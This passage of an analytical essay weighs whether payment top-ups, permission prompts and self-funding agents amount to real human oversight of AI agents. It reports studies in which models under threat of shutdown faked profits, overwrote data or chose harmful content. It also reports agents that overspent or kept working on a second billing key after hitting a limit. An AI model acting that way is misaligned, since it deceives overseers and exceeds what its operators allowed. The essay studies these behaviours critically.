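For example, an employee filling in a form about how the company supervises its agents might truthfully write that a manager approves their funding every week. Nobody might then ask for a log review or narrower access to the customer records, because the company seems to have a human in the loop already.

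Companies that build agents often promise that approval prompts and pause buttons will keep users in control. Passi and Singh (2026) challenge this promise in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, they argue that such safeguards work only when users can recognise a mistake and step in before its consequences spread. A billing page does not enable users to do either. A separate position paper, *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, finds the same weakness in the European Union's AI Act. It supports human oversight as a safeguard but argues that the Act's version relies on doubtful assumptions about people's judgement, what they can know and who in an institution is responsible.

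The Act expects human overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's output, guard against automation bias, and override or reverse its actions. A retailer that cited its top-ups as evidence of oversight could show that it had the power to stop the agent, but it would have almost no evidence that it met the other requirements.

Counting top-ups as oversight could do more harm than good if it makes a company even a little less likely to read the agent's logs. Suppose a weekly reading of the logs would catch half of all serious faults, and a top-up without any reading catches one in twenty. Suppose also, in the top-up's favor, that it catches only faults the log reader would have missed. Counting top-ups as oversight then adds 5 percentage points to the share of faults caught. But if it also makes the company 10 points less likely to have anyone read the logs, it removes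 10% of 50%, or 5 points, which cancels the gain.

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have documented a company that skipped proper oversight because it had top-ups. The criticism is a plausible guess about how organisations behave. It also concerns a company's belief about its top-ups, which the company could correct without changing how it pays.

### The case for keeping a weak check

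Defenders of the top-up can accept most of this and still want to keep it. Their strongest support comes from the same research. Bainbridge advises automatic shutdown for any process that can be shut down simply and cheaply, because a person who hasn't been running it won't know enough to step in well. In *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a brief for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Endsley likewise calls for a "safe fallback state". For an agent that tracks prices, being switched off for a few days is reasonably close to such a state.

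Mitchell and colleagues point out that some of their remedies, such as audits and rotating staff, don't depend on an overseer's judgement, so they keep working as it gets worse. An empty balance also stops an agent without depending on that judgement. The research on complacency gives reason to doubt that people will examine an agent when they pay for it, but not that the agent will stop if nobody pays.

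The defence covers only manual top-ups. An empty balance stops sound and faulty agents alike, at a time unrelated to any fault. Bainbridge's advice also assumes that stopping does little harm. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable, and some agents may be more like the aircraft than the price tracker. Where failure takes only seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to the failure itself, and thought engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences were unacceptable. PocketOS needed that kind of protection, which no payment schedule could have provided.

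Keeping the manual top-up takes the retailer a few minutes a week and occasionally means losing some price data. It makes sense for the retailer to keep it, record it as a spending control, and leave the form's human oversight line blank until someone has arranged to read the logs.

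## The view that agents should earn their own running costs

Other people want to eliminate the weekly payment. They think an agent should charge for useful work and pay its own bills, and should stop running if nobody will pay for it. Many of them build on cryptocurrency networks, where software can hold and spend money without a bank account. Their goal is an agent that can sustain and extend its own operation without human involvement, which *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls a self-sovereign agent.

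### Automaton

The main example is Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software that its creator, Sigil Wen, announced in February 2026. On its first run, an automaton creates a cryptocurrency wallet and starts work on an instruction from the person who launched it. From then on it pays for its own model calls, servers and web addresses, and has to find ways to earn the money. Conway Research's rule is that "if it cannot pay, it stops existing."

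The software monitors the balance, and when money is short, the automaton switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks. When money is nearly gone, it keeps model use to a minimum while "seeking any path to revenue", and at zero it stops. This is awkward for safety because a cheaper and probably weaker model has to decide which paths to revenue are acceptable just when the need for money is greatest.

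Three fixed rules are meant to guide that decision. The first forbids harm, deception and theft, and overrides everything else, including the automaton's survival. The second allows it to earn only through honest work that others pay for voluntarily. The third forbids it to misrepresent itself, but requires it to guard its reasoning and not to obey strangers. An automaton can rewrite its code but not these rules, and it passes them on to any new automaton it starts.

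The software logs all changes the automaton makes to itself and limits how fast it can make them. The person who launched the automaton can audit those changes, read the logs, check its status and add money. Conway Research describes no spending cap other than the automaton's balance.

The creator can therefore check on the automaton at any time, but no longer has a regular occasion to do so. The automaton still stops by default, as the retailer's agent does, but this now depends on inaction by its customers rather than by its creator.

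*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a second design, in which an agent on a public blockchain pays its bills from its own account instead of relying on a patron. The protocol charges the account every cycle, whether or not the agent agrees, and rejects the cycle if the balance is below a set floor.

When Automaton launched, a human was still funding the agents. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen was loading $1,000 of server credit at a time, the agents were using it up within minutes, and he had maxed out his personal credit cards. He said thousands of automatons were running but was vague about which of them made money, or how. Whether such agents can break even is a separate question from whether they should have to.

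### Arguments for removing the funder

Wen begins by saying that models are already capable enough to do valuable work, but that they still need someone's permission to rent a server or buy a domain, because a person has to sign in, hand over a credential or authorise a payment first.

He has a point about small purchases. If a person's time costs $40 an hour, a minute spent approving a payment costs 67 cents, about 13 times the price of a five-cent data query. But the retailer doesn't have to approve each purchase individually. One top-up can cover thousands of small payments, and a rule can automatically approve any payment below a threshold.

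*The Agent Economy* (2026) extends the argument by claiming that manual oversight becomes physically impossible with millions of agents. Five minutes a week for each of a million agents comes to about 2,100 full-time jobs. That would be a lot for one company, but most agents have an operator who benefits from them and could spare five minutes a week.

A better argument is that customers are good judges of usefulness. If the retailer's agent sold its price reports to other shops for $2 a day, it would need 15 subscribers to cover its $30 daily running cost. Each subscriber would spend their own money, use the reports daily and be free to cancel. Together they would probably know more about the reports' quality than a finance clerk looking at a line on an invoice.

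Proponents also argue that a useful service should keep running after its developer stops paying attention to it. A prepaid agent stops when its developer changes jobs, which is helpful if nobody wants it but a nuisance if 15 shops do. An agent that earns its own costs would keep running while the shops paid for it and stop if nobody did. The weakness is that the subscribers can keep the agent running, but none of them has agreed to read its logs or fix its faults.

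### What the builders say

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 developers, founders and researchers for 60 to 90 minutes each about why they build agents that hold their own money. They also analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 summit on agents and the Ethereum blockchain. They found interviewees by emailing known developers and following up referrals. The results show what motivates some insiders, but not how common each motive is.

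The main motive was distrust of people. One interviewee said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said that investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no person can sell off its assets. Some builders run their agents inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator can't read or alter.

The other two views mostly assume that the operator is honest. An operator who can top up an agent's account may also be able to empty it or change the agent's instructions, so customers who have deposited money with the agent have reason to want the operator locked out. But this would also prevent an honest operator from correcting a fault. Hu and colleagues treat this as the central dilemma, since a kill switch would restore the human control that the design is supposed to remove.

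Convenience was another motive. One interviewee said that "no one has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction" and that an agent can carry out an organisation's policy after the people who wrote it have left.

### Truth Terminal and money without customers

An agent's income can be only loosely related to useful work. An early example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey began as a performance-art experiment. From June 2024, it posted provocative and absurd messages on Twitter. It asked for money, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Its fans then launched a cryptocurrency token, GOAT, whose total value reached a speculative peak of $1 billion.

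At $30 a day, $50,000 would run the retailer's agent for four and a half years, even if no customer found it useful. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said that crypto users regard the money they put into such agents as game tokens and don't much care if they lose it. Such payments measure the attention an agent attracts rather than its usefulness. Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold Truth Terminal's assets, with trustees to guide its development, which would have put people back in charge of the money.

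Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue tokens and produce new agents, links survival to the market more directly. A developer told Hu and colleagues that the team had added a switch that stops an agent's server if the agent's market value falls for two weeks. The switch would remove an unpopular agent but not a harmful one whose token was rising.

### Harm that customers don't pay for

The main objection is that customers judge the service they buy and have little reason to ask whether it harms others. For example, if the retailer's agent got unusually accurate prices by breaking into suppliers' computers, its subscribers would see excellent reports and renew.

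Write *V* for what the service is worth to its customers each day, *c* for its running cost and *H* for the harm it does to everyone else. Then:

- customers who judge well will keep the agent running only if *V* ≥ *c*
- the agent is worth running only if *V* ≥ *c* + *H*

If *V* is $45, *c* is $30 and *H* is $100, the agent can stay in business while leaving the world $85 a day worse off. The suppliers bear the harm, but they aren't customers, so they have no payment to withhold.

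Customers don't always judge well, either. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on the choices of simulated customers, who compared pairs of sales pitches for real products. After one form of training, a Llama model won about 56% of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Human participants also preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but the figures come from different training methods. The other model, Qwen, became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales. The paper gives decent evidence that training for sales can increase deception, though from a low base, and weaker evidence that the deception caused the extra sales.

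Even honest, satisfied customers don't control what an agent does with its profits. The oil companies Jensen described had plenty of willing buyers and still wasted billions on exploration. A successful automaton is supposed to spend its surplus on starting new automatons, without needing customers' approval.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to Automaton within days of its launch. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he told Wen that lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI was bad for the world, and that today it mostly produces "slop". COAI Research's *Position* treats Automaton as part of the risk of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems need them less.

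Proponents can reply that human funders also overlook how an agent makes its money. A shop owner whose agent costs $30 a day and brings in $45 has a strong incentive to keep paying and not ask how it gets its prices. Automaton at least puts a ban on harm above its own survival, and its code is public. Wen presents this openness as a safety measure, arguing that others would otherwise develop such agents in private. In *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, Christopher (2026) accepts Buterin's criticism but still wants more experiments like Automaton, preferably in controlled settings.

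The reply is fair as far as profit goes, but the shop owner also has a reputation and a bank account, and the suppliers can sue. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees thought the team remained legally responsible for its agent because the team controlled whether the agent kept running. If nobody has that control, it is harder to say whom the suppliers should sue. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet alone doesn't free an agent from that control, because operators can still shut down the models or servers it uses.

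### Experiments on survival pressure

The proponents' reply also depends on agents obeying the ban on harm when their money runs out. Researchers have run several simulations in which a language model learns that it will be removed if it doesn't earn enough. None used an agent with real running costs, so they apply to Automaton only by analogy.

The best-controlled of these studies is *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026). In each round, a model read about a real event, then chose a meme and an online community to post it in. Popular posts earned points. Some memes were harmful, for example because they used slurs or presented invented claims as fact, and the instructions warned that moderators might remove them. Ten models played under normal conditions and under pressure, which meant a higher target, elimination for missing it, a history of losses and language that blamed the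 model. All ten chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points.

That comparison changed four things at once, so Sakib and colleagues then varied them separately. They ran three models through the same 33 events from the same starting position.

| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Urge the model to maximise points | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
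| Add threatening language only | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Raise the target, without elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Add elimination for missing the target, in calm language | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
| Make the wording aggressive as well | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |

Only the elimination rule made a clear difference, raising harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. That rule is also the part that most resembles Automaton's. The interval for that increase nearly reaches zero, though, so the true effect could be small.

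In this simulation, the best harmful meme earned about half as much on average as the best harmless one, once the risk of removal was included. In a tournament among the ten models, the three that chose harmful memes least often took the top three places. These results give some support to market discipline, but the researchers had built the penalty for harm into the market, and real markets often lack one. Losing also didn't prevent the harm, because the losing models had already posted their harmful memes.

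The models may not have been trying to preserve themselves. When Sakib and colleagues had them advise a client under the same pressure, harmful choices rose by a further 9.1 points on average. The models may simply have taken the elimination rule to mean that points mattered most.

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports more dramatic behaviour from a weaker design. The researchers had four models report a company's finances, five times each, and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. No model faked the results in the two profitable years, but in the three loss-making years that followed, the models reported false profits in 7, 10 and then 14 of the 20 runs. In some of these runs, they also overwrote the original data. The researchers didn't run the loss-making years without the threat, so the models might have faked profits anyway, perhaps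 to please the board.

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to an agent's real finances. Five small models spent "energy" on every token they produced, earned it by answering test questions and shut down when it ran out. When each model was told to maximise its own energy, the three smallest lasted all 30 rounds in every run, while the two larger ones averaged 14 and 5. The larger models used more tokens and spent more energy on each, so survival depended more on low energy use than on size. The models could also sabotage the available jobs for little energy, but only one did, four times across all runs. Every version of the experiment kept the shutdown rule, so the results can't show how the threat of shutdown affected the models' behaviour.

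Two other simulations gave conflicting results. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), agents running on a Qwen model shared a battery carefully until it was empty, then all turned to a forbidden power source. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), 16 agents had to spend resources on upkeep to stay in a game. They made 11 or 12 trades when upkeep was low, 29 when it was moderate, and none when it was extreme, when most ran out of resources within a few turns. Nearly every upkeep level had only one run, so the peak could be due to chance.

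No sound experiment yet shows how an agent behaves when it has to earn its own running costs. A fair test would give identical agents real work and a real balance, refill the balance automatically for half of them, and compare how the two groups earned their money.

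## Whether people examine what they are asked to approve

Defenders and critics of the top-up agree that a prepaid agent stops when nobody pays, but they disagree about whether people who pay look at the agent's work first. The best evidence concerns a similar mechanism, the permission prompt, in which an agent pauses and asks a person to allow its next action.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

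Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study and allowed or refused its requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the command did no damage.

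Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it let through. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

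With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, but the figure may not apply outside the study. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped a disk, so a developer with months of work at stake might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

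The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people before and after they tired. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the command's position.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default in Claude Code, and the finding that people review poorly supported that decision. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more guarded. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the company accepted that people who already reviewed every action carefully might be worse off relying on it.

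Anthropic's data from real use also favour the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm.

Even with generous allowance for all this, most testers approved a dangerous command that was in front of them.

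### What a rejection rate measures

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval before starting work.

These figures don't measure attention, because a rejection rate doesn't show how many problems people catch. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 10, for a rejection rate of 1%, while a careless reviewer who refuses 30 harmless prompts and approves all 10 dangerous ones has a rate of 3%. An approval rate of 97% could therefore come from excellent reviewers with a well-behaved agent. Distinguishing them from people who aren't reading requires a test like the planted command. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations run such tests routinely, by putting known errors into an agent's output and counting how many the overseer finds.

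The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't necessarily mean that people examine them more closely than single prompts. People reject plans for many reasons, most of which probably have nothing to do with safety, such as the plan being too ambitious, using the wrong library, or misreading the request. A plan also contains more to object to. If a plan has 16 steps and a reader has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the reader will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39% of plans without giving any step more thought than a single prompt gets.

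Still, people don't reject two plans in five by reflex, and someone who objects to the twelfth step of a plan must have read that far. The gap is decent evidence that people engage more with one large decision than with each of many small ones. It is unknown how many more mistakes they catch as a result.

Interviews with people who use these tools suggest much the same. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants looked more closely when a task was important or an action could do real damage, and less closely when they trusted the agent or were short of time. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating a run of approvals as a settled preference, since it may only show that the person was tired of being asked. They also want tools to let people refuse one action without ruling out the whole approach.

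### Approving a purchase

Commands are hard to read, which may explain some of the testers' failures, but purchases are easier to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the assigned tasks called for.

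One group of 34 people approved or refused each action individually, and allowed 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Twelve let the agent add $12 of travel insurance, and 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass. Thirty allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. Excluding the phone call, the group allowed about 32% of the unrequested actions.

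This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how people approve an agent's payments, and the result is fairly encouraging. About two-thirds of the group refused each purchase. They decided quickly, spending an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. But the prompt named the item and the price in plain language, and the money was imaginary. They also lost nothing by refusing, whereas a shop manager who wants tomorrow's price report has a reason to approve the payment.

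Yan asked another group of 35 to set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For spending money, 31 of the 35 chose "ask". Most of them then approved each purchase when the agent asked, with 19 (61%) approving the insurance and 19 approving the lounge pass. The comparison with the first group isn't clean, because only people who had chosen "ask" saw these prompts and Yan added some of the group after the initial random assignment.

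Participants also rated their own control highly under every arrangement Yan tested, including the one that let through the most misbehavior by the agent. A retailer who insists on making every top-up personally could similarly feel in charge of the agent, even if nobody has looked at its orders.

### What the request shows

A request can be harmless in itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so to spot the problem the reviewer has to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

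Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe. They divided the volunteers into four groups of 20 and varied how much each group could see.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
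| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with more information approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took longer and refused slightly more legitimate ones. It is uncertain whether arranging the facts well helped people who had all of them. The estimated effect ranges from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. The volunteers were unpaid, the groups were small, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

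Even the group with the short description caught 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study, but the two figures aren't comparable. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review requests, and half of those were malicious, so they had good reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. The retailer's situation is much closer to that of the testers, since its agent may go for months without a serious fault.

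A billing page, which describes no action at all, would belong above the first row of the table.

### A plan's timing and less than a prompt's content

A top-up resembles a plan in its timing. It happens once a week, covers a large block of work, and involves enough money for a small shop to notice. If people give more thought to fewer, larger decisions, the person paying $210 should think more carefully than someone clicking through prompts.

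Top-ups differ from plan approvals in most other respects. A plan describes what the agent is about to do, and a user who dislikes part of it can send it back with corrections before any harm is done. A top-up comes after the week's work, doesn't describe it, and offers only a choice between paying and stopping. Even an alert payer has nothing to examine except a number. They may well notice when a balance that used to last seven days lasts only two, but they can't tell from the number whether the agent spent a week placing wrong orders at the normal cost.

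Buying $30 at a time while the agent is new turns one fairly large decision into seven small ones, so each gets less attention. The loss is probably small, because seven payments a week is far fewer than the number of prompts in a coding session.

No one has yet directly tested whether operators examine an agent's work when they top up its funds or renew its budget. Such a test wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could plant the same visible fault in many operators' agents, have half the operators top up weekly and half pay by invoice, and compare how soon each group found it.

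The nearest available finding is about who notices unusual spending. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that engineers typically spot an unexpected cost as it happens but have no authority over the budget, while finance departments have the authority but may learn of the problem from an invoice weeks later. Although this finding concerns wasted money rather than an agent's conduct, it gives some support to the worry that finance clerks can refuse to pay but don't know when to.

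### Users who turn the prompts off

Many Claude Code users switch off approval requests, and experienced users do so more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have reached 750 sessions do so in over 40%. In the later post, Anthropic adds that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

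*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Inadequate review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action, with some reports in both groups. One such prompt asked to run a setup script without showing its contents. Accident reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people don't report the sessions that go well.

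Auto-recharge is the equivalent step for a top-up. Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive named Jenkins who builds his own agents and had set his account to add $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. He didn't think about the charges until he saw the total. Many of his company's staff have limits and must ask for approval to exceed them, but he had exempted himself. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the evidence on plans and prompts, since he overlooked the individual charges and noticed only the large sum.

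Anthropic's usage data also show that experienced users interrupt Claude more often than new users do, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. A turn is one stretch of work between a person's instructions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but that they now watch the work and step in when they want to change something instead of approving each step in advance.

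That reading is plausible, but there are others, several of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, so newcomers may not have changed the setting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have interrupted more from the beginning than those who stopped earlier. Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, as the tool got better at the hardest tasks.

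People interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction in about 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Some of these interruptions are the kind of oversight that matters for the retailer, and some are ordinary collaboration.

More importantly, a person can only interrupt an agent while watching it. The typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds and the user is usually at the keyboard, but nobody is watching when the retailer's agent places an order at four in the morning. The usage data are therefore weak evidence that someone will step in between top-ups. They do count against the claim that people who stop giving approvals have stopped paying attention, and they suggest that experienced supervisors prefer to choose when to look, whereas a top-up request arrives whenever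 the balance runs out.

### Train drivers and the warning horn

Railways have for decades used a safety device that stops a machine unless a person responds. On Britain's main lines, the Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the driver's cab as the train approaches a signal at caution or stop. If the driver doesn't press a button within a few seconds, the brakes come on.

The designers assumed that a driver who pressed the button had registered the warning. McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, surveyed 277 drivers and found that 155 of them (56%) had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. Most of those drivers said it had happened between one and six times, and a few said it happened every day.

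McLeod and colleagues also had a small sample of data from a train's recorder. In 7 of the 11 horn warnings it contained, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn began, apparently after seeing the magnet on the track that triggers it. When the driver did wait for the horn, the average response took 0.6 seconds. The sample covers only one driver on one route on one day, but it shows that a driver can come to press the button without waiting to hear the warning. A fast response isn't proof of inattention, because the driver may have read the signal well before reaching the magnet.

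On 24 May 2023, a suburban train in Brisbane passed a red signal by about 64 metres and stopped some 296 metres behind another train. Nobody was hurt. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Signal passed at danger involving passenger train TE43* (2025), the driver had about 25 years' experience and had already acknowledged 20 warnings over the previous few stations. The driver then acknowledged the warning for the red signal, cancelling the automatic braking, and later couldn't remember doing so.

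Habit was only part of the cause. The driver had just had a sneezing fit and tested positive for Covid-19 about 12 hours later, and the ATSB lists both the sneezing and the frequent warnings as contributing factors. A better-known British case is a weaker example of acknowledgement by habit than the Brisbane one. In 1999, a driver leaving Paddington station in London cancelled three warnings and passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, and the collision killed 31 people. Stanton and Walker, in *Exploring the Psychological Factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove Rail Accident*, attribute the accident to a combination of errors, including the driver's mistaken belief that he had set a device meant to remind him of the signal ahead.

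A top-up has the same basic design. The empty balance acts as the brake, and the payment acts as the button that releases it. But 20 warnings in one trip come far more often than a retailer's 20 top-ups in five months. *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, by McLeod, Walker and colleagues, quotes an earlier writer, Allen, on the risk in dense traffic of "frequent canceling action degenerating into a reflex action". That risk depends mostly on frequency, so it applies to someone in a large company who tops up 40 agents from a queue, and much less to the shop manager.

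In the railway system, the horn sounds the same whether the signal ahead is yellow or red. The Australian investigators thought this made the system less useful, because drivers often hear the horn when they only need to be careful, and there is no separate sound for when they must stop. A low-balance email has the same weakness, because it looks the same after a good week as it does after a week in which the agent sent every order to the wrong supplier.

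### Four weekly reviews

Even if any single review is poor, defenders of the top-up can point out that there will be another one next week. If a problem persists, several weak checks may add up to a decent one.

Suppose the retailer's agent starts placing the same bad order every morning, and whoever makes the top-up also glances through the list of orders. Let *p* be the chance of noticing the problem at any one review. If the reviews are independent, meaning that missing the problem one week has no bearing on whether the person misses it the next, then:

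- chance of catching it within *k* reviews = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- average number of reviews until someone catches it = 1 / *p*

If *p* is 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's study, four weekly reviews have a 44% chance of catching the problem. Catching it takes a little over seven weeks on average, by which time the agent has placed about 51 bad orders. If *p* is 5%, the chance over four reviews falls to 18.5%, and the average wait rises to 20 weeks, or 140 bad orders.

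The 13.6% figure is a weak fit for this purpose, because a list of orders is easier to read than a shell command and Yan's participants did much better with purchases. But if the payer sees only the billing page, *p* is close to zero for a problem that doesn't change the cost, and adding more reviews won't help.

The assumption that the reviews are independent is harder to defend than the figure, because the same manager, with the same habits, will be looking at the same list every Monday. A bad order that has been there for three weeks has also started to look normal, and the manager has already paid for the agent three times with that order in view.

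Differences between people weaken the result further. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether everyone occasionally catches such commands or a few careful people catch most of them. Suppose 17% of reviewers are careful and notice the problem 80% of the time, while the rest never notice it. The average at the first review is 0.17 × 0.80 = 13.6%, the same as before. But after four reviews, nearly all the careful people have noticed the problem and nobody else has, so the total is about 17% of reviewers instead of 44%. Any mixture of careful and careless reviewers with the same average will fall short of 44%, as long as each person's chance stays the same from week to week.

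Some problems get easier to see with time, which makes later reviews more useful than the first. After a month of duplicate orders, for example, boxes have piled up in the stockroom, and the manager may notice the fault without opening the list.

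## Whether an empty balance or an expired credential stops an agent in time

If nobody notices a fault, the operator has to rely on something running out to stop the agent. Defenders of the top-up say its main strength is that an empty balance stops an agent whether or not anyone is paying attention. This works only if the agent's balance can run out and does so soon enough. Neither condition held for two operators in 2026, who discovered the problem from their bills.

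### The DN42 bill

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose volunteers practise the techniques that internet providers use to connect with each other. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that asked the volunteers on 9 May 2026 to register it so that it could index the network. The agent said it had a deadline because its key for AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, would expire the following week. It also said it needed its operator's permission to write the registration code, so the volunteers told it to ask.

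The operator said yes, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a retelling of Lan Tian's account. Later that day the agent submitted its plan to scan the network every hour from five large rented servers with a combined capacity of 100 gigabits per second, though many volunteers had connections of one gigabit per second or less. The plan was also hopeless, because scanning a single standard subnet at that speed would have taken about a thousand years.

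By then the agent had already rented the servers, and it kept reminding the volunteers that the servers were "consuming credits with each passing hour". The volunteers had seen within minutes that something was wrong. They had no access to the operator's AWS account and no wish to save the operator money, so they set the agent pointless tasks to waste its tokens and cloud spending.

The operator stopped the agent about a day after it first appeared, explaining, "the cost too high and much charges on card". An email to the DN42 mailing list then gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, which sells controls for agents, adds that the operator blamed repeated deployments of one template, each duplicating servers and other services. All these figures come from the operator's own messages.

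The operator had given explicit approval, which is more than a top-up requires, but this approval didn't limit the cost. The agent had asked for permission to write code, which a person can grant without thinking about servers. The operator noticed the card charges, but a day late. Kelly points out that the public record doesn't show whether the operator had set up spending alerts, so the case isn't evidence that an alert failed.

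The bill also protected only the operator. The volunteers, who had read and understood the plan and were able to reject it, kept the scan off their network by refusing the agent's registration request. They still hadn't accepted the request when the operator stopped the agent.

The expiring key would have taken much longer than the card to stop the agent. At $6,531 a day, a key with a week left would have allowed about $45,700 of further spending. Even then, expiry would only have prevented new requests. Servers that an agent has already rented keep running and costing money until someone shuts them down.

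### A limit on one account

The second operator had more controls. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the operator describes splitting a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in July 2026. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription with a usage limit. After one session reached the limit, its work continued on a separately billed API key belonging to the operator's own application. On 19 July alone, that key accounted for 1,917 requests, 62 million tokens and about $453.

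The operator had set a $600 monthly spending limit for the organisation, with alerts at 80% and 100%, and a separate $600 monthly cap on auto-recharge. During the incident, three automatic recharges of $114.99, $110.74 and $103.52 went through, totalling $329.25, well below the recharge cap. Spending for the month came to $812.47, 35% over the spending limit. Without the day of the incident, it would have been about $359.

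The operator noticed the charges on the billing dashboard. The agent's own request log contained none of the paid calls, and the operator doesn't mention receiving either alert. Google had also billed the operator for use of a Gemini key, but the live application used the same key, so the operator couldn't work out the agent's share. Both companies declined to refund anything.

Of the controls in these two cases, the subscription limit is the most like an empty prepaid balance. It stopped the session from doing more work on the subscription, but the work continued because the agent had access to a second way of paying. As one reply to the post put it, "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost."

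This is a serious problem for the argument that an agent stops by default when nobody pays, which holds only if the balance is the only money the agent can reach. The retailer could let its $210 run out and find the price tracker still running on a key that somebody had created for the shop's website.

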